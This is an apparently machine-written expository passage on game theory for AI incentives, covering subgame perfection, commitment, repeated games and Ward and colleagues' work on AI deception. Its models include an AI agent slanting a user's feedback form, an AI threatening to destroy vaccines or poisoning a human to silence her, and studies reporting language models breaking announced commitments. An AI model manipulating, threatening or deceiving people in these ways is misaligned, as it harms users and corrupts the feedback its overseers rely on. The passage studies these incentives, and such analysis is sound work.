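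The table below compares outcomes at $v = -1$ when the human has different information. Where there are several equilibria, it shows the one that is best for her among those that survive trembles.

| What the human sees | How often the agent manipulates | Payoffs (agent, human) |
|---|---|---|
| The form's slant | Never | 2, 3 |
| An alarm with 80% hits and no false alarms | Never | 2, 3 |
| The same alarm with 10% false alarms | 3/11 of the time | 1.91, 1.91 |
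| Nothing | Always | 0, 0 |

In the equilibrium with false alarms, the human's payoffs determine how often the agent manipulates, and the agent's payoffs determine how often the human refuses. If manipulated feedback were worth 4 to the agent instead of 3, the agent would still manipulate 3/11 of the time, but the human would refuse after two-thirds of alarms. Halving the false-alarm rate to 5% would reduce manipulation to 3/19, or about 16%, because the human would have more reason to believe an alarm.

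The exact refusal rate is hard to justify as a prediction about a person. After an alarm, she gets the same expected payoff from either choice, so she has no reason of her own to refuse exactly 5/11 of the time. That rate is needed only to keep the agent indifferent.

The noisy alarm also allows much worse equilibria, in which the human refuses every form, the agent manipulates at least 27/29 of the time, and both players get 0. At that rate, even a form that sets off no alarm has at least a 3/4 chance of being slanted, so she has no reason to accept it.

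Trembling hand perfection doesn't rule out this outcome, in which the agent manipulates and the human always refuses to give feedback. If she mistakenly gives feedback as often after an alarm as after silence, the agent still does better by manipulating, and she still does better by refusing. When she could see the form, total refusal relied on an empty threat to reject even-handed forms. Here she can't tell which forms are even-handed, so refusing them all is a reasonable response to an agent that nearly always manipulates.

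### Equilibria that rest on beliefs

The human's threat to refuse after an alarm at $v = 1$ is not credible because giving feedback is better for her whatever she believes about the form. In the job market game, however, whether the firm's plan to reject non-graduates is a good one depends on what it believes about them.

When half of all workers are hard-working, the game has the two kinds of equilibrium described earlier, in which either nobody or everybody goes to university. In their 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues add a third, in which lazy workers don't go, hard workers go half the time, and the firm hires every graduate and four-fifths of non-graduates. They also find that the firm can keep everybody at university while hiring up to three-fifths of non-graduates.

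The game has no proper subgame, so subgame perfection keeps the equilibrium in which everybody goes to university.

To see whether it survives mistakes, suppose that hard workers fail to go to university with probability $\epsilon_h$ and lazy workers with probability $\epsilon_l$. Since the two types are equally common, the probability that a non-graduate is hard-working is

$$\mu = \frac{\epsilon_h}{\epsilon_h + \epsilon_l}$$

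Hiring this applicant gives the firm $3\mu - 2(1-\mu)$, and rejecting them gives it $-\mu$, so rejection is better whenever $\mu$ is below 1/3. If lazy workers make the mistake three times as often as hard workers, $\mu$ is 1/4 and the firm should reject. If both types make it equally often, $\mu$ is 1/2 and the firm should hire, which would destroy the equilibrium. Trembling hand perfection requires only one suitable pattern of mistakes, so the equilibrium survives because of the first case.

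Lazy workers may make this mistake more often. If the firm rejects all non-graduates, skipping university lowers a hard worker's payoff by 4 and a lazy worker's by only 3. Wolitzky describes a stricter standard, Myerson's proper equilibrium, in which mistakes that lower a player's payoff more are vanishingly rare compared with those that lower it less. Under that standard, the firm should conclude that a non-graduate is almost certainly lazy, so the equilibrium survives again.

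Forward induction, which treats an unexpected action as deliberate rather than mistaken, supports the same conclusion. A lazy worker would skip university if the chance of being hired without a degree were above three-fifths, but a hard worker would do so only if it were above four-fifths. An applicant who has deliberately skipped university is therefore more likely to be lazy.

A human's beliefs can also deter manipulation. Suppose she can see that a form is slanted but not how badly. In three-quarters of cases, any slanted form the agent can send is mild, and giving feedback on it is worth 1 to her. In the remaining quarter, it is severe, and giving feedback is worth −1. The agent knows which case it is in, and its payoffs are the same in both.

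In one equilibrium, the agent always manipulates. A slanted form then has a one-in-four chance of being severe, so giving feedback on it is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 to the human on average, and she gives it. In another equilibrium, she refuses every slanted form and the agent never sends one. Her refusal is reasonable if she thinks an unexpected slanted form is more likely to be severe than mild.

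The good equilibrium survives trembles if the agent is more than three times as likely to send a slanted form by mistake when the slant is severe as when it is mild. But nothing in the payoffs suggests that it would be, since manipulating subtracts 2 from the agent's payoff whether the slant is mild or severe. If mistakes were equally likely in both cases, the human would think the form was probably mild and accept it. Her threat isn't empty, but it depends on a suspicion she has no particular reason to hold.

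In their 2021 paper, Hammond and colleagues took a player's beliefs to be the probabilities that follow from the policy profile and did not discuss them further. This works for events with positive probability. But if everybody goes to university, the profile gives non-graduates probability zero, so it does not determine how likely a non-graduate is to be hard-working.

Sequential equilibrium, which David Kreps and Robert Wilson introduced in 1982, makes these beliefs part of the solution. As Wolitzky sets it out, the analyst specifies a strategy for each player and, at every information set, the player's probabilities for the nodes in it. These must meet two conditions:

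- At each information set, the player's strategy is the best available one given those probabilities and the other players' strategies.
- The probabilities are the limit of those that Bayes' rule gives when every action has a small chance of happening, with the same pattern of mistakes behind everybody's beliefs.

Sequential equilibrium is slightly weaker than trembling hand perfection with separate mistakes at each information set, because it requires strategies to be best only in the limit as mistakes vanish. For example, peace in the cyber-war game is a sequential equilibrium because each agency believes the other will not attack, and so does as well by holding back as by attacking. Wolitzky notes that the two standards usually predict the same outcomes unless payoffs are tied.

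Adding sequential equilibrium to influence diagrams would thus not remove the equilibrium in which everybody goes to university, or the one in which the human refuses every slanted form. But the analyst would have to state the belief that supports each: that at most a third of non-graduates are hard-working, or that at least half of unexpected slanted forms are severe. A reader could then judge whether that belief is plausible, which is difficult when the solution lists only decision rules.

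## Can a threat to withhold feedback be made credible?

The human's threat in the feedback game is empty because she can still choose to give feedback after she sees the form. Once she receives a slanted form, giving feedback gets her 1 and refusing gets her 0, and the AI agent can work this out in advance. She would do better if she could bind herself to the threat before the agent acts.

Economists have studied such moves since at least the 1930s, when Heinrich von Stackelberg analysed markets in which one firm fixes its output first and its rival has to adapt. Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that a bargainer can gain by giving up some of their options, provided the other side knows. Game theorists call this commitment. A player adopts a decision rule that they can't later abandon, and the others learn of it before they choose.

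### Binding herself in advance

Fixing the human's decision rule turns her decision node into a chance node. If the rule is "give feedback only if not manipulated", the agent's best choice is to behave well, and she gets a utility of 3. Subgame perfection places no condition on her response, because it is no longer a decision.

A one-agent diagram in which she ignores slanted forms implicitly makes the same assumption. Unless she would ignore them anyway, the modeller has assumed a commitment that she never made.

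The modeller can instead make commitment one of her choices. She gets an extra decision at the start, whether to bind herself to the rule or stay free, and an arrow from this decision shows that the agent observes it. A new chance node determines whether the agent receives feedback. This node copies what she decides once the form arrives if she is free, and follows the rule if she is bound, even if she would then prefer otherwise.

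Solving this diagram backwards gives the following outcomes, with the agent's payoff first:

| Her first move | The agent's form | Feedback? | Payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay free | Slanted | Yes | 3, 1 |
| Bind herself | Even-handed | Yes | 2, 3 |

The outcome in the second row is subgame perfect because she does better by binding herself and every later choice is the best one in its subgame. Commitment raises her payoff from 1 to 3, so she would give up as much as 2 units of payoff to commit. The agent would give up as much as 1 unit to stop her.

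Instead of making refusal automatic, she can leave a deposit with a third party and lose it if she fills in a slanted form. If the deposit is worth $d$ to her, giving feedback on a slanted form now brings her $1 - d$, so refusing is better for her whenever $d > 1$. The agent then sends an even-handed form, and she gets the deposit back. This works only if the third party's threat to keep the deposit is also credible.

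The agent also has to see that she has bound herself. Without the arrow from her first decision to the agent's, binding herself makes no difference after an even-handed form and lowers her payoff by 1 after a slanted one. There is still a Nash equilibrium in which she binds herself at least a third of the time and the agent behaves well. It is subgame perfect, because her first decision and the agent's now rely on each other. But it is not trembling-hand perfect, since staying free is better if there is any chance of a slanted form, and it no longer exists if the act of binding itself lowers her payoff at all.

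Announcing a rule does not bind an agent to follow it. *When Agents Lie* (2026) measured how often language models playing repeated games broke commitments they had announced. In the diner's dilemma, where a group splits a restaurant bill equally and everyone is tempted to order something expensive, a GPT model broke its commitments 97% of the time and a Claude model 27%. In a game about overusing a shared resource, the Claude model broke 54% of its commitments and a Llama model 10%.

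AI agents can also make binding commitments, and the next section includes one that uses such a commitment to make its own threat.

### What if the agent doesn't know?

In their 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues add an extra node above every variable in a diagram to stand for its probability table or decision rule. These are the same nodes that the relevance test adds one at a time. Arrows between them show which tables and rules a player takes into account when choosing a rule. Hammond and colleagues call the result a mechanised game, and they use it to distinguish two kinds of outside change, or intervention:

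- A pre-policy intervention happens before the players choose their decision rules. They know about it and can adapt.
- A post-policy intervention happens after they have chosen, so their rules stay as they were.

Hammond and colleagues consider two cases in the job market game, where half of all workers are hard-working. If a lottery sends a random half of workers to university and the firm knows this, the firm learns nothing about temperament from a degree. It therefore hires everybody, and the worker gets 4.25 on average. If instead someone forces every worker to go to university without the firm's knowledge, the firm still uses the rule it chose for the original game. They calculate that the worker then gets 3.5 if the firm was hiring graduates and −1.5 if it was rejecting them.

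The distinction matters even more in the feedback game. In the subgame perfect equilibrium without commitment, the agent manipulates and the human gets 1. Changing her rule to "give feedback only if not manipulated" can lower or raise her payoff. If the change is post-policy, the agent still sends a slanted form, she refuses it, and both get 0. If the change is pre-policy, the agent sends an even-handed form and she gets 3.

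Hammond and colleagues emphasise that the difference depends on what the players know, not on the order of events. If the agent learned its behaviour from users who always responded and cannot find out that she is different, her commitment has the effect of a post-policy intervention, even if she made it a month before the form arrived. She will refuse the slanted form and lose the benefit of giving feedback without having deterred the agent.

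Mishra, Fox and Wooldridge (2024), in *Characterising Interventions in Causal Games*, extend this to changes that only some of the players know about. They model commitment as an intervention on the leader's decision rule, and illustrate it with a game in which the leader chooses a row and the follower a column:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 2, 1 | 4, 0 |
| Bottom | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |

Without commitment, the leader always does better with Top, so the follower chooses Left and the leader gets 2. If the leader visibly commits to Bottom, the follower switches to Right and the leader gets 3.

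The leader can do better still by committing to a random choice. If the leader commits to a coin toss between the rows, the follower expects 0.5 from Left and 1 from Right, so the follower chooses Right and the leader gets 3.5 on average. The leader can raise the probability of Top as high as two-thirds, which makes the follower indifferent between Left and Right. If the follower still chooses Right, the leader gets about 3.67.

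A secret commitment to Bottom is worse than none. The follower still expects Top and chooses Left, which gives the leader 1. (Mishra and colleagues print 2 for this case, but their payoffs for Bottom and Left give 1.)

Their framework also allows someone to announce a change and then reverse it. In a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the game's designer tells one prisoner that mutual cooperation will set both free, waits for her to choose her policy, and then withdraws the offer. The human in the feedback game could do something similar by making a commitment in front of the agent and secretly undoing it before the form arrived. The agent would behave well and she would get 3, as with a real commitment. But an agent that knew she could undo the commitment would find her threat no more credible than before.

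### Binding herself to an unreliable alarm

The human may not be able to see whether a form is slanted. In the previous section, she had an alarm that sounded for 80% of slanted forms and 10% of even-handed ones. When manipulated feedback was worth 1 to her, her best choice was to ignore the alarm, so the agent manipulated the feedback and she got 1.

Suppose she can bind herself to refuse whenever the alarm sounds, for example with software that discards her response. The agent still gets 1.8 by behaving well and 0.6 by manipulating, but she can no longer drop the plan and ignore the alarm, so the agent behaves well and she gets 2.7. The commitment is worth 1.7 to her, a little less than when she could see the form.

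She can do better by refusing after only some of the alarms. The agent is indifferent if she refuses after 5/11 of them, as in the previous section, so she only has to commit to slightly more than that. If she refuses after half the alarms, the agent gets 1.9 by behaving well and 1.8 by manipulating, and her payoff rises to 2.85.

For other alarms, let $h$ be the share of slanted forms that set off the alarm and $f$ the share of even-handed forms that do. Refusing after every alarm deters manipulation if $3h \geq 1 + 2f$. If 10% of even-handed forms set off the alarm, it only has to catch at least 40% of slanted ones.

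Keeping this commitment is harder, though. When she could see the form, she never had to refuse, because the agent never sent a slanted one. Here the alarm still goes off for one even-handed form in ten. If the agent is behaving well, she knows every alarm is false, and refusing lowers her payoff by 3. The deposit therefore has to be worth more than 3 to stop her from responding, up from just over 1 when she could see the form.

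### Playing more than once

Refusing a slanted form might also be worthwhile if it affected how the agent treated her later. Suppose the two play ten rounds of the original game, in which she can see the form, and both know that the tenth is the last. In round ten, refusing can't affect any later round, so she would give feedback on a slanted form, and the agent sends one. Nothing she does in round nine can change that, so she would also give feedback on a slanted form then, and the agent manipulates in round nine too. The same argument applies to every earlier round. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the agent manipulates in every round and she gets 1 each time.

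Selten found the same pattern in 1978 in a game about a chain store. A new competitor decides in each period whether to enter the market, and the store wants a reputation for fighting. *Entry Deterrence with Public Signals* (Dilmé and Kolb, 2026) explains that every competitor enters in the unique subgame perfect equilibrium, however many periods there are. In 1982, Kreps and Wilson, and separately Milgrom and Roberts, showed that this result reverses if there is even a small probability that the store is a "tough" type that always fights. A normal store then fights early on to look tough, and competitors stay out until near the end.

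A similar calculation works for the feedback game. Suppose a new agent plays each round after seeing the earlier ones, and the human cares about later rounds as much as the current one. With a small probability $\varphi$, she is a stubborn type who refuses every slanted form.

In the last round, an ordinary human gives in, so the agent expects $3(1-\varphi)$ from manipulating. It behaves well if $\varphi$ is at least 1/3.

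With two rounds left, an ordinary human has a reason to refuse, because looking stubborn could bring her 3 instead of 1 in the last round. But if $\varphi$ is below 1/3 she can't refuse every time, since a refusal would then tell the next agent nothing. In equilibrium, she refuses just often enough that a refusal raises the probability that she is stubborn to exactly 1/3. (The last agent then manipulates half the time, which leaves her willing to do either.) By Bayes' rule,

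$$\frac{\varphi}{\Pr(\text{refusal})} = \frac{1}{3}, \quad \text{so} \quad \Pr(\text{refusal}) = 3\varphi$$

The agent behaves well if this probability is at least 1/3, so $\varphi$ needs to be at least 1/9. Each additional round divides the required $\varphi$ by three. With ten rounds left, a one in 59,049 chance that she is stubborn is enough to deter the agent.

If the game has no fixed last round, she can have a reason to refuse without any doubt about her type. Let $\delta$ be her discount factor, which is how much a payoff in the next round is worth to her compared with the same payoff now. If she is perfectly patient but each round has only a probability $\delta$ of being followed by another, the calculation is the same. Suppose one agent and one human play as follows:

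- The agent sends even-handed forms, and the human gives feedback.
- If the agent sends a slanted form, she refuses it, and both then carry on as before.
- If she ever gives feedback on a slanted form, the agent manipulates in every later round, and she gives feedback every time.

When a slanted form arrives, refusing it brings her 0 now and 3 in every later round. Giving feedback brings her 1 now and 1 in every later round. She does at least as well by refusing if

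$$\frac{3\delta}{1-\delta} \geq \frac{1}{1-\delta}, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \delta \geq \frac{1}{3}$$

The agent has no reason to manipulate, since it would get 0 instead of 2 in that round and its later payoffs would be the same. If she has already given in once, both players repeat the equilibrium of the one-round game, and neither can gain by changing strategy. The threat is therefore part of a subgame perfect equilibrium whenever $\delta$ is at least 1/3.

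If manipulated feedback is worth $v$ to her, with $v$ between 0 and 3, the condition becomes $\delta \geq v/3$. Subtle manipulation is again the hardest to deter. If a slanted form removes only a tenth of the value of her feedback, so that $v$ is 2.7, she needs a discount factor of at least 0.9.

Repetition makes a credible threat possible but doesn't guarantee one. However patient she is, there is still a subgame perfect equilibrium in which the agent manipulates in every round and she always gives feedback. Even in the good equilibrium, once a slanted form has arrived, both players would gain if she filled it in just this once and they then went back to normal, because refusing gives them both 0 in that round. Her threat therefore only works if they can't agree to make exceptions. The agent's part, which is to manipulate after she has given in, is easier to believe because it gets 3 per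 round that way and would get only 2 by forgiving her.

An influence diagram has a finite number of nodes, so it can represent any finite number of rounds but not an endless game. If the human's payoffs are known, every finite version has only one equilibrium, in which the agent always manipulates. A finite diagram can also represent the version with a possibly stubborn human, with her type as a chance node that only she observes.

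A single-round diagram could also include the value of future rounds in its payoffs. With $\delta = 1/2$ and $v = 1$, her payoff after a slanted form would be 3 for refusing and 2 for giving feedback, so subgame perfection would keep the threat. But these numbers assume that the agent will return to good behaviour if she refuses and manipulate forever if she doesn't. So the modeller would have to choose an equilibrium of the endless game before drawing the diagram.

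### Do people refuse when it costs them?

So far, the human has always taken the higher payoff. Experiments on the ultimatum game test whether people do this. A proposer suggests how to divide a sum of money, and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. If both care only about money, subgame perfection predicts that the responder will accept any positive offer, so the proposer will offer very little.

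People don't play this way. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers in a 2004 meta-analysis. Proposers offered 40% of the money on average, and responders rejected 16% of offers. Responders rejected smaller shares more often, and rejected offers less often when there was more money to divide. *Evidence of general economic principles of bargaining and trade* (Lin, Brown and colleagues, 2020) used about 20,000 observations from classroom experiments and found that responders accepted equal splits more often, and more quickly, than slightly unequal ones.

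These rejections don't necessarily contradict subgame perfection. A responder who dislikes unfair treatment may prefer getting nothing to accepting a small share, and the prediction fails only because it counts nothing but money. Fehr and Schmidt proposed a formula for such preferences in 1999, which *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models* (2025) uses to analyse ultimatum games. A player who gets $x_i$ while the other gets a larger amount $x_j$ has utility

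$$U_i = x_i - \alpha\,(x_j - x_i)$$

where $\alpha$ measures how much the player dislikes being behind. In the feedback game, a slanted form gives the human 1 and the agent 3, so answering it is worth $1 - 2\alpha$ to her. Refusing leaves them equal at 0. If $\alpha$ is above 1/2, she prefers to refuse, and her threat is credible without any commitment or repetition.

A taste for punishment therefore lowers $v$, the value to the human of manipulated feedback. The agent responds by behaving well, so she gets 3 and never has to punish it. A human without this taste would get only 1, so she would benefit if the agent believed she had it.

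The payoffs of 1 and 3 correspond to an ultimatum offer of a quarter of the money. A responder with $\alpha$ at 1/2 is indifferent between accepting and rejecting that offer. The 16% rejection rate is an average over all offers, many of them close to equal, so the rate for an offer of a quarter was probably higher.

The agent may not know which kind of human it is facing. In a single round, at least a third of humans would have to be willing to refuse feedback to deter manipulation. If only 16% were, the agent would expect 0.84 × 3 = 2.52 from manipulating and would do it. With two rounds and a new agent in each, the share needed to protect everyone in the first round is only 1/9, so 16% would be enough.

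People may not feel the same way about an AI agent. In an ultimatum game, the proposer keeps money that the responder could have had, whereas a user may not care how much reward an algorithm collects. On the other hand, *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that people find it more appropriate to reject an offer from a language model than one from a person. A user might also withhold feedback because she objects to being manipulated, whatever the agent gains from it.

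Some ultimatum experiments ask responders to state which offers they would accept before any offer arrives. Oosterbeek and colleagues found that responders were less willing to accept offers under this method. People may therefore plan to refuse offers that they would accept if actually faced with them, as the human does when she bluffs. Higher stakes also made rejection less common, so the human may be least likely to carry out a threat to refuse when the feedback is most valuable to her.

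### How do language models respond to threats?

The agent in the feedback game also has to predict what the human will do and act on that prediction, and language models don't do this consistently. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models on 38 types of game. Some were ten-round games in which the players could cooperate or defect and knew which round was last. Backward induction predicts no cooperation in any round.

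Gemini 3 Pro cooperated at least 54% of the time through round nine but never in round ten, the final round, when its opponent could no longer retaliate. An agent like this might behave well in the repeated feedback game until the last form. By contrast, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated in about 56% of final rounds, whereas people typically do so in 10% to 20%. GPT-5 Nano almost never cooperated in any round.

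Affonso suggests that the Claude models may value cooperation for its own sake, but acknowledges that they may not have applied backward induction. The newest models completed only one trial for each combination of game and opponent. Cooperation also fell from 50% in GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% in GPT-5 Nano, so the results for one model are a poor guide to its successor.

Most of the cooperative models retaliated. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 93% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and less than 5% of the time after a defection. But defecting in a prisoner's dilemma also gives the higher payoff in that round, so this isn't evidence that the models would accept a lower payoff to punish an opponent, as the human in the feedback game must.

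Ultimatum games do test costly refusal. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises several studies in which language models rejected low offers, as people do, unless the researchers instructed them to act as purely rational maximisers. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), prompting models to feel sadness or disgust made most of them reject unfair offers more often, as these emotions do in people. The paper notes that the models may have learned this pattern from their training data, because the ultimatum game is so widely discussed.

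*AI Arms and Influence* (2026) placed language models in simulated nuclear crises, where they made 285 explicit threats of the form "if you do this, I will do that". Opponents de-escalated on the next turn after 27% of these threats, but some might have done so anyway, so we can't tell how many threats worked. GPT-5.2 made 241 of the threats but often failed to back them up, while Claude made 34 and usually acted in line with them. When the models reasoned about whether to believe a threat, they referred to the other side's past actions. Even so, opponents de-escalated about equally often after threats from GPT-5.2 (27%) and Claude (29%).

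A model may also respond to a threat that should have no force. In preliminary experiments for *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats. But even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to ordinary ones, and the researchers had to instruct them not to. The researchers suspect that the training data contain few pointless threats, and that threats in the data that look pointless usually work. The human's bluff might therefore deter such a model, even though subgame perfection rules this out.

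## Which incentive findings about AI agents survive subgame perfection?

Researchers use influence diagrams to reach conclusions such as "this AI agent has an incentive to manipulate its user". If the game has several equilibria, such a conclusion may hold in only some of them. Subgame perfection rules out some equilibria, so whether the conclusion survives depends partly on which equilibria it was about.

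### Some equilibria or all of them?

Anything that happens in all of a game's Nash equilibria also happens in all its subgame perfect equilibria, because they are a subset of the Nash equilibria. Something that happens in only some Nash equilibria may happen in all, some or none of the subgame perfect ones, depending on which equilibria are ruled out because they rest on empty threats.

In their 2023 paper, Hammond and colleagues answer a question about a game with a set of values, one for each equilibrium. An analyst can then ask whether a statement is true for some or all of the values, or report the highest and lowest. In the job market game, for example, the payoff to a worker who went to university is {3.5, 4}. The worker gets 3.5 if everybody goes to university and 4 if only half of the hard workers do. The equilibrium in which nobody goes is excluded because we observed the worker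 going. If we instead learn that the worker's rule is to go to university whatever their temperament, the only possible value is 3.5.

In the feedback game, with manipulated feedback worth 1 to the human, the answers change as follows:

| Question | Nash equilibria | Subgame perfect equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent manipulate? | In some | In all |
| Can the human's plan to refuse deter it? | In some | In none |
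| What does the human get? | Between 1 and 3 | 1 |

Suppose we then see the agent send an even-handed form in this game. No subgame perfect equilibrium is consistent with that observation, so the set of answers is empty. Either the payoffs in the diagram are wrong, or the players are not reasoning as subgame perfection assumes.

The set of subgame perfect equilibria can also be empty before anyone observes anything. The four-player game with the coin toss has no subgame perfect equilibrium, so any claim about all of its subgame perfect equilibria is trivially true, as is the opposite claim. A finding survives in a useful sense only if the game has at least one such equilibrium.

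### What counts as an incentive to influence someone?

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, define an incentive by comparing an equilibrium with what would have happened if the agent had played badly. Let $\pi$ be a Nash equilibrium in which agent $i$ uses policy $\pi^i$ and the other players use $\pi^{-i}$. The agent has an incentive to influence a variable $V$ if it has some policy $\hat\pi^i$ that is not a best response to $\pi^{-i}$, such that

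$$\Pr\nolimits^{\pi}(V) \neq \Pr\nolimits^{(\hat\pi^i,\,\hat\pi^{-i})}(V) \quad \text{for every best response } \hat\pi^{-i} \text{ to } \hat\pi^i$$

In other words, $V$ would have been different whichever optimal response the other agents had chosen to the agent's mistake. The definition covers variables the agent changes as a side effect, as well as those it changes because doing so is useful.

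In an informal account of the vaccine game, discussed below, Ward and colleagues define two further incentives. An agent with an incentive to influence another player's action has a manipulation incentive if the influence leaves that player worse off, and a cooperation incentive if it leaves that player better off.

Under these definitions, the agent in the feedback game has no manipulation incentive, even though in the subgame perfect equilibrium it manipulates the human with a slanted form and lowers her payoff from 3 to 1. She gives feedback whether the form is slanted or even-handed, so the agent has no incentive to influence her action, which a manipulation incentive requires. Her action is the same in both cases because her decision node records only whether she responds. If the diagram also let her choose her answers, and the slanted form led her to choose more flattering ones, the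 agent would be influencing her action and the definition would count this as manipulation.

If manipulated feedback is worth −1 to her, the agent does have an incentive to influence her decision. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the agent behaves well and she gives feedback, but she would refuse if it manipulated. She gets 3 in the first case and 0 in the second, so this is a cooperation incentive. The other Nash equilibrium, where she refuses every form, has no such incentive because all the agent's policies give it 0, which leaves no bad policy to compare with.

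Under this definition, refinement can both remove and add incentive findings. It leaves fewer equilibria at which an analyst looks for an incentive, so a finding can disappear. If the analyst also requires the other players' responses to be subgame perfect, fewer responses count as optimal. Because an incentive must hold for every optimal response, a new finding can then appear.

Suppose that before the agent and the human play, a company chooses how heavily to weight users' feedback, and both of them see its choice. Manipulated feedback is worth −1 to the human if the weight is heavy, because a slanted form would then harm her, and 1 if the weight is light. The company gets 1 for choosing the heavy weight and 0 for the light one, whatever happens afterwards. In the subgame perfect equilibrium, the company chooses the heavy weight and the agent behaves well.

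To test whether the company has an incentive to influence the agent's choice of form, we suppose that the company chooses the light weight by mistake. Under the Nash standard, the human might then bluff and the agent might still behave well, so the form might not change and the company has no incentive. Under subgame perfection, the human can't bluff, so the agent manipulates and the form changes, which gives the company an incentive.

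### A threat to destroy vaccines

The vaccine game in Ward and colleagues concerns a manipulation that relies on a threat. Two humans each have an AI assistant that makes vaccines. There are two types of vaccine, and if $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers made, team $j$ gets

$$R_j = \theta_j N_1 + (1-\theta_j) N_2$$

where $\theta_j$, between 0 and 1, measures how much that team's human prefers the first type. She knows $\theta_j$ but her AI doesn't. The humans say which type they prefer, and then each AI makes either 90 of one type or 50 of each. One AI, the manipulator, can commit to a threat to destroy all the vaccines. It uses the threat to stop the other team's human, the target, from telling her own AI the truth.

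Suppose the manipulator's human has $\theta = 0.8$ and the target has $\theta = 0.2$. Both teams' vaccines count towards both payoffs, and the target's AI believes what she tells it. The manipulator demands that the target ask for the first type.

| What happens | Manipulator's team | Target's team |
|---|---|---|
| The target tells the truth, and the vaccines are kept | 90 | 90 |
| The target asks for the first type | 144 | 36 |
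| The target tells the truth, and the vaccines are destroyed | 0 | 0 |

If the target believes the threat, she does better to give in, because she then gets 36 instead of 0. But once she has told the truth, the manipulator gets 90 by leaving the vaccines alone and 0 by destroying them. Destroying them lowers its payoff whenever its human places some value on both types. The finding that the AI manipulates therefore depends on the assumption that it can commit to its threat, and here the AI benefits from commitment rather than the human.

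Without commitment the threat is not credible, but subgame perfection may not remove it. The manipulator has to infer its own reward from what its human says, so its best decision rule can depend on her rule for choosing what to say. Her best rule depends on what the target's AI makes, and that AI relies on the target's rule for choosing her words. Any proper subgame that contains the decision to destroy the vaccines therefore also contains the target's statement. Trembling hand perfection does remove the threat. In a perturbed game the target tells the truth at least occasionally, and destroying the vaccines then lowers the manipulator's payoff whatever it believes about $\theta$.

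In the informal version by Ward and colleagues, the AI poisons its target so that she can't give any feedback. The AI only has to gain from the poisoning itself. It doesn't have to carry out a plan later, so there is no threat whose credibility needs testing.

With independent preferences, the manipulator can gain by poisoning the target. Suppose the target is equally likely to prefer either type. If she speaks, her AI makes 90 of the type she names, which is worth 45 on average to the manipulator's team, whatever its own $\theta$. If she is silent, her AI does best by making 50 of each, which is worth 50. Poisoning her therefore gains the manipulator 5 on average, minus any utility it loses by doing so. This finding holds under any of the refinements.

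### Can shared values remove the incentive?

To discourage manipulation, Ward and colleagues propose giving the AI a shared value prior, the assumption that different humans want similar things. In the vaccine game, the AI assumes that $\theta$ differs by less than a small $\epsilon$ between the two humans. The manipulator can then learn about its own reward from what the target says, which gives it a reason to listen to her instead of silencing her.

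They state that $\epsilon \leq 1/18$ is small enough. The bound follows from the numbers of vaccines. Making 50 of each is worth 50 whatever $\theta$ is, while 90 of the first type is worth $90\theta$ and 90 of the second is worth $90(1-\theta)$. Making 50 of each is therefore best if

$$\frac{4}{9} < \theta < \frac{5}{9}$$

If the humans name different types, one has $\theta$ above 1/2 and the other below. Their values differ by less than $\epsilon$, so both lie within $\epsilon$ of 1/2. If $\epsilon$ is at most 1/18, the distance from 1/2 to 5/9, the AI can conclude from a disagreement that it should make 50 of each. With $\epsilon = 0.1$ it couldn't be sure, because its own human might have $\theta = 0.58$ and the target 0.49, and then 90 of the first type would be worth 52.2 to its team.

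If all pairs of preferences that satisfy the assumption are equally likely and $\epsilon = 1/18$, listening to the target gains the manipulator only about 0.1 per game on average. The humans name different types in only one game in 35, and in those games switching to 50 of each gains the manipulator about 3.3 on average.

The larger effect comes from the two teams wanting the same vaccines. If the target speaks, her AI almost always makes 90 of the type that the manipulator's human also prefers, which is worth about 67 on average to the manipulator's team. If she is silent and her AI makes 50 of each, the result is worth 50 to them. Poisoning her now loses the manipulator about 17, so the prior does discourage manipulation in this example.

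Ward and colleagues list several weaknesses of the proposal. Influencing someone may be worth more to an AI than learning from them, even if their values are similar. Some manipulation is informative, since whether a person gives in to a threat reveals something about what they want. An AI that values information might also interrogate people for as much of it as possible. And the assumption may be false, in which case the AI misjudges what people want and the teams may fail to cooperate.

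Rohin Shah objected in a comment that the solution is temporary at best, because once the AI has learned as much as it can about its reward, it gains nothing more by listening and will start to manipulate. He was also wary of building in an assumption that might be false, especially if the benefits didn't last. Ward replied that the AI might stay uncertain for longer if its human were also unsure of her preferences, or if those preferences changed over time. He wasn't sure that he endorsed the prior, but thought that an assumption about the training environment was the right type of solution.

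Shah's objection doesn't involve an empty threat, so refinement doesn't answer it. The calculation above suggests a partial answer, which is that an AI that has finished learning still has no reason to silence someone who wants the same thing. But this only helps if people's values really are similar, whereas the AI's beliefs about those values were enough to make listening seem worthwhile.

Ward and colleagues also prove a result that doesn't depend on any equilibrium. If a manipulator can make a target behave however it likes, and the behaviour it chooses doesn't depend on her preferences, then nobody can learn anything about those preferences from her behaviour. The same is true for an observer who can't tell whether she is being manipulated. The observer can learn something if the manipulator treats targets differently, for example because some are harder to control, and the observer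 knows what the differences are.

### A human and a robot with the same goal

Threats should matter less if the AI and the human want the same thing. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, also known as an assistance game, models this situation. A human and a robot act together and share a reward, but only the human knows what the reward depends on, so the robot has to infer this from her actions.

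Hammond and colleagues draw such a game as a diagram with three time steps. They take all the actions before the robot's last one as given. This leaves a single decision, so they can apply tests from one-agent diagrams without choosing an equilibrium. The robot may have a response incentive, meaning that every optimal policy responds to the human's preferences, which the robot learns about from her last action. It may also have an incentive to control the next state of the world, because a path runs from its action through that state to the reward.

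To extend the finding to the whole game, an analyst needs to know what the players do earlier in the game. Suppose they follow the pair of policies with the highest expected reward. This pair is a Nash equilibrium, because a change by either player produces another pair, and no pair has a higher expected reward.

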